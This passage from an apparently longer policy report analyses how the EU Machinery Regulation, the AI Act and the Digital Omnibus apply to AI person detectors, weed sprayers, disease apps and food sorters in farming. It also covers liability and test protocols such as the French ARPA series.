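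The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps adjusting itself in the field clearly qualifies, but the regulation does not mention models that a developer trains, freezes and ships in the same version to every customer.

The recitals suggest that a frozen model falls outside the higher-risk group, because they exempt "software incapable of learning or evolving". Other passages point the same way, referring to a machine's "learning phase" and to its behaviour evolving after sale. But the exemption covers software programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which describes a trained model poorly. The recitals also call for outside assessment partly because the systems are opaque and depend on data, and both are true of frozen models. Piovaccari and colleagues place autonomous machines with AI-based safety systems in the higher-risk group and make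 no exception for frozen models.

The narrower reading, which excludes frozen models, fits the wording better, but a manufacturer cannot be sure that authorities or courts will agree. The table shows who would assess a person detector under the narrower reading.

| Person detector | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Keeps learning after sale | A notified body |
| Frozen and sold separately | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
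| Frozen and built into the manufacturer's own robot | Apparently the manufacturer alone |

Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially listed as a way to show compliance. The second row follows from a separate list, which includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". The third row follows because that list does not mention detectors built into a machine. This distinction makes little sense for safety, since the same software could miss the same person in either case.

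Retraining creates another difficulty. Suppose a manufacturer collects images from its customers' robots and uses them to train a new model, which it sends out every spring. Each version stays fixed while in use, but the robots' behaviour changes from year to year. The initial risk assessment must cover updates that the manufacturer foresees. A planned update does not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment, because that term covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan.

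The European Commission can later add detectors whose trained models stay fixed to the higher-risk list. It would have to consider accidents and serious close calls, which member states must report every five years. As in California, these reports will help only if they distinguish driverless machines from ordinary ones.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, classes a safety component of a machine as high-risk if the product also needs third-party assessment under the relevant product law. On the narrower reading, a frozen detector built into a robot would therefore also be exempt from the high-risk duties. The list below gives the main duties and what they could mean for a person detector.

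| Duty | Application to a person detector |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable dangers and test the detector against measures and thresholds set in advance |
| Data quality | Train and test on images that represent the people, crops and regions where the machine will work |
| Human oversight | Let a person understand the system's limits, notice problems and stop the machine |
| Accuracy and robustness | Reach a suitable level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and cope with faults and changing conditions |

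These duties would fill some gaps in the Machinery Regulation. In particular, a buyer would learn how accurate the detector is, information that makers of driverless tractors have not generally published.

The duties were due to apply to machinery in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment and policing, the duties apply from 2 December 2027.

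The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The Commission must instead write requirements for high-risk AI systems into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the duties in the table and those on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

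Until the Commission's rules apply, a robot sold from January 2027 has to meet the Machinery Regulation as it stands. For up to 18 months, neither that regulation nor the AI Act will specifically require the images used to train the robot to be representative.

Tractors were already in Section B. The AI Act also amends the tractor law, as the Act's full title, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for tractors, but has no deadline for doing so.

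### Objections from industry and the replies

The main argument for the change was that manufacturers faced two overlapping laws. For example, both laws could cover a vision system that detects people, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will no longer need to assess the AI component and the whole machine separately.

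The overlap was probably smaller than this suggests. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the AI Act already let companies build its checks into their existing risk and quality management. A stronger reason for delay was the late arrival of the standards that companies needed to show compliance.

Manufacturers had also complained of a lack of direction. *Rechtliche Grundlagen* (Hipp and Hummel, 2024), a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA, lists "No guidance from politics" among the conditions facing driverless farm machinery. It gives no figure for the cost of compliance. Cost matters most to small firms, which make up about 98% of companies in the machinery sector, and the Machinery Regulation requires notified bodies to consider these firms' needs when setting fees.

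In response to concerns about weaker protection, EUROGIP says that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. KAN, the German safety commission, wants systems that detect people more reliably than current ones do, but moving the rules from one law to another does not achieve that.

The digital rights group EDRi objects to both the delay and the move. In *AI Omnibus deal*, it argues that machinery law was not designed to protect workers from AI that monitors them or sets their pace of work. This concern is reasonable for robots that work alongside fruit pickers, for example, but less relevant to a person detector, whose main risk is physical injury. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

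### Four farm systems under these rules

The table applies both laws to four systems from earlier sections. The person detector has two rows because the result depends on the vehicle.

| System | Whom or what a miss mainly harms | Covered by the Machinery Regulation? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector on an approved tractor | People nearby | No | Probably, but detailed rules have no deadline |
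| Person detector on a field robot | People nearby | Yes | Yes if it keeps learning, doubtful if frozen |
| Weed detector on a spot sprayer | The crop | The sprayer is, but missed weeds are not | No |
| Disease app | The crop | No | No |
| Food sorter | People who eat the food | The machine is, but missed plastic is not | Almost certainly not |

A weed detector that keeps learning does not need assessment by a notified body, because finding weeds is not a safety function. The Machinery Regulation's rules for sprayers are meant to protect the environment. A sprayer must put the pesticide on "target areas" and minimise losses elsewhere, and the manufacturer must test each type of sprayer. A false alarm goes against the purpose of this rule if the target is the weed, but not if it is the whole field. The sprayer does not have to find the weeds under either reading, although missed weeds caused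 the lasting damage in the Arkansas trial.

The instructions must also explain the adjustments needed to get the pesticide onto the target. A farmer could argue that this includes explaining what the sprayer will hit at each sensitivity setting. See & Spray's screen did not show this in the dye study.

An app that diagnoses plant diseases is not a machine, since it has no moving parts. Diagnosing plants is also not among the AI Act's high-risk uses, and the Act does not require the app's diagnoses to be accurate. If the app works as a chatbot, it must generally make clear to users that they are dealing with AI.

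Food sorters are harder to classify. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health is. A camera that grades apples by colour is clearly not a safety component. One that removes hard plastic might be, because a miss could injure whoever eats the food. Even then, it would be high-risk only if the sorter also needed third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation does not list sorters, and it defines the danger zone as the area in or around the machine, which excludes the place where the food is eaten.

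### What other laws require

EU pesticide law puts most of the responsibility on the user. Farmers must follow the product label, and professional users need training. They are also supposed to monitor pests and spray only when necessary, so a farmer who sprays because of a wrong diagnosis is still responsible for the decision. Inspectors must check most professional sprayers every three years, but the required checks cover pumps, nozzles and leaks, not cameras.

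Under food law, a company must not sell unsafe food, even if its sorter accepted it, and must control hazards through HACCP. The EU generally limits total aflatoxin to 4 parts per billion in cereals for consumers, but allows up to 10 in maize that a plant will sort or treat first. The rules thus provide for sorting but set no minimum recall, the share of contaminated grains that a machine must detect. Compliance also depends on the incoming maize, so a plant with a poor sorter can comply if it starts with clean maize, and a plant may have to reject a badly contaminated lot even if its sorter is good.

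General product law gives farmers limited protection. The EU's product safety regulation covers consumer goods, so it excludes most farm equipment. A new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. A walker injured by a defective robot could claim compensation under the directive, but it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. A farmer who loses a commercial crop because a system missed a weed or made a wrong diagnosis would therefore usually have to rely on the contract with the supplier.

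### Test protocols for farm robots

Piovaccari and colleagues conclude that no internationally recognised process exists for certifying driverless farm machines, although Japan and France have test protocols. Japan's National Agriculture and Food Research Organization (NARO) tests tractors that work with an operator in or near the field. Testers place three obstacles in front of and behind the tractor, in its warning and hazard zones. The tractor has to detect the obstacles, warn people nearby and stop without touching the obstacles. The standard obstacle represents a seated person, and the protocol has no separate test for detecting people.

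The French research institute INRAE developed four protocols with robot manufacturers, under the name ARPA:

- ARPA 1 uses the same standard obstacle in calm conditions, first straight ahead of the robot and then to the side.
- ARPA 2 repeats the detection test in a chamber with artificial fog and rain. A first run without the obstacle can show whether the weather alone causes false alarms.
- ARPA 3 checks that the robot stays inside an irregular field shaped like a whale.
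- ARPA 4 uses a heated child dummy in a field or orchard. It stands, lies along the robot's path and lies across it.

ARPA 4 comes closest to what KAN asks for, but it does not include kneeling people or adults. Even if a robot stopped for the dummy ten times in each of the three positions, those 30 successes would show with 95% confidence only that it fails to stop less than about 10% of the time.

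Before formal testing, developers can get help from agrifoodTEF, a network of test facilities that the EU helps to fund. One of its services, described in agrifoodTEF's *Assessment of Hazard and Risk for Autonomous Agricultural Robots*, takes two to five weeks. Experts review the robot's design, its existing risk analysis and the conditions in which it is meant to work. They then assign risk levels and recommend improvements. They normally work remotely from documents, with an optional visit of one or two days.

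This could help a small company find a dangerous assumption early, but it does not measure how often the robot misses people. The report is not a certificate, and the Machinery Regulation bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their independence, so a company needs a different body for any compulsory assessment.

Some of the missing standards are in preparation. Hipp and Hummel describe a European project on driverless soil-working machines. The project planned to deliver a draft to ISO in 2025 and later align it with the Machinery Regulation. In September 2024, VDMA set up a task force to test sensors and their software together. VDMA aims to state the probability that a given system detects a given object at a given distance in given conditions. Regulators could use such figures to compare machines, but they would still have to decide what probability is high enough.
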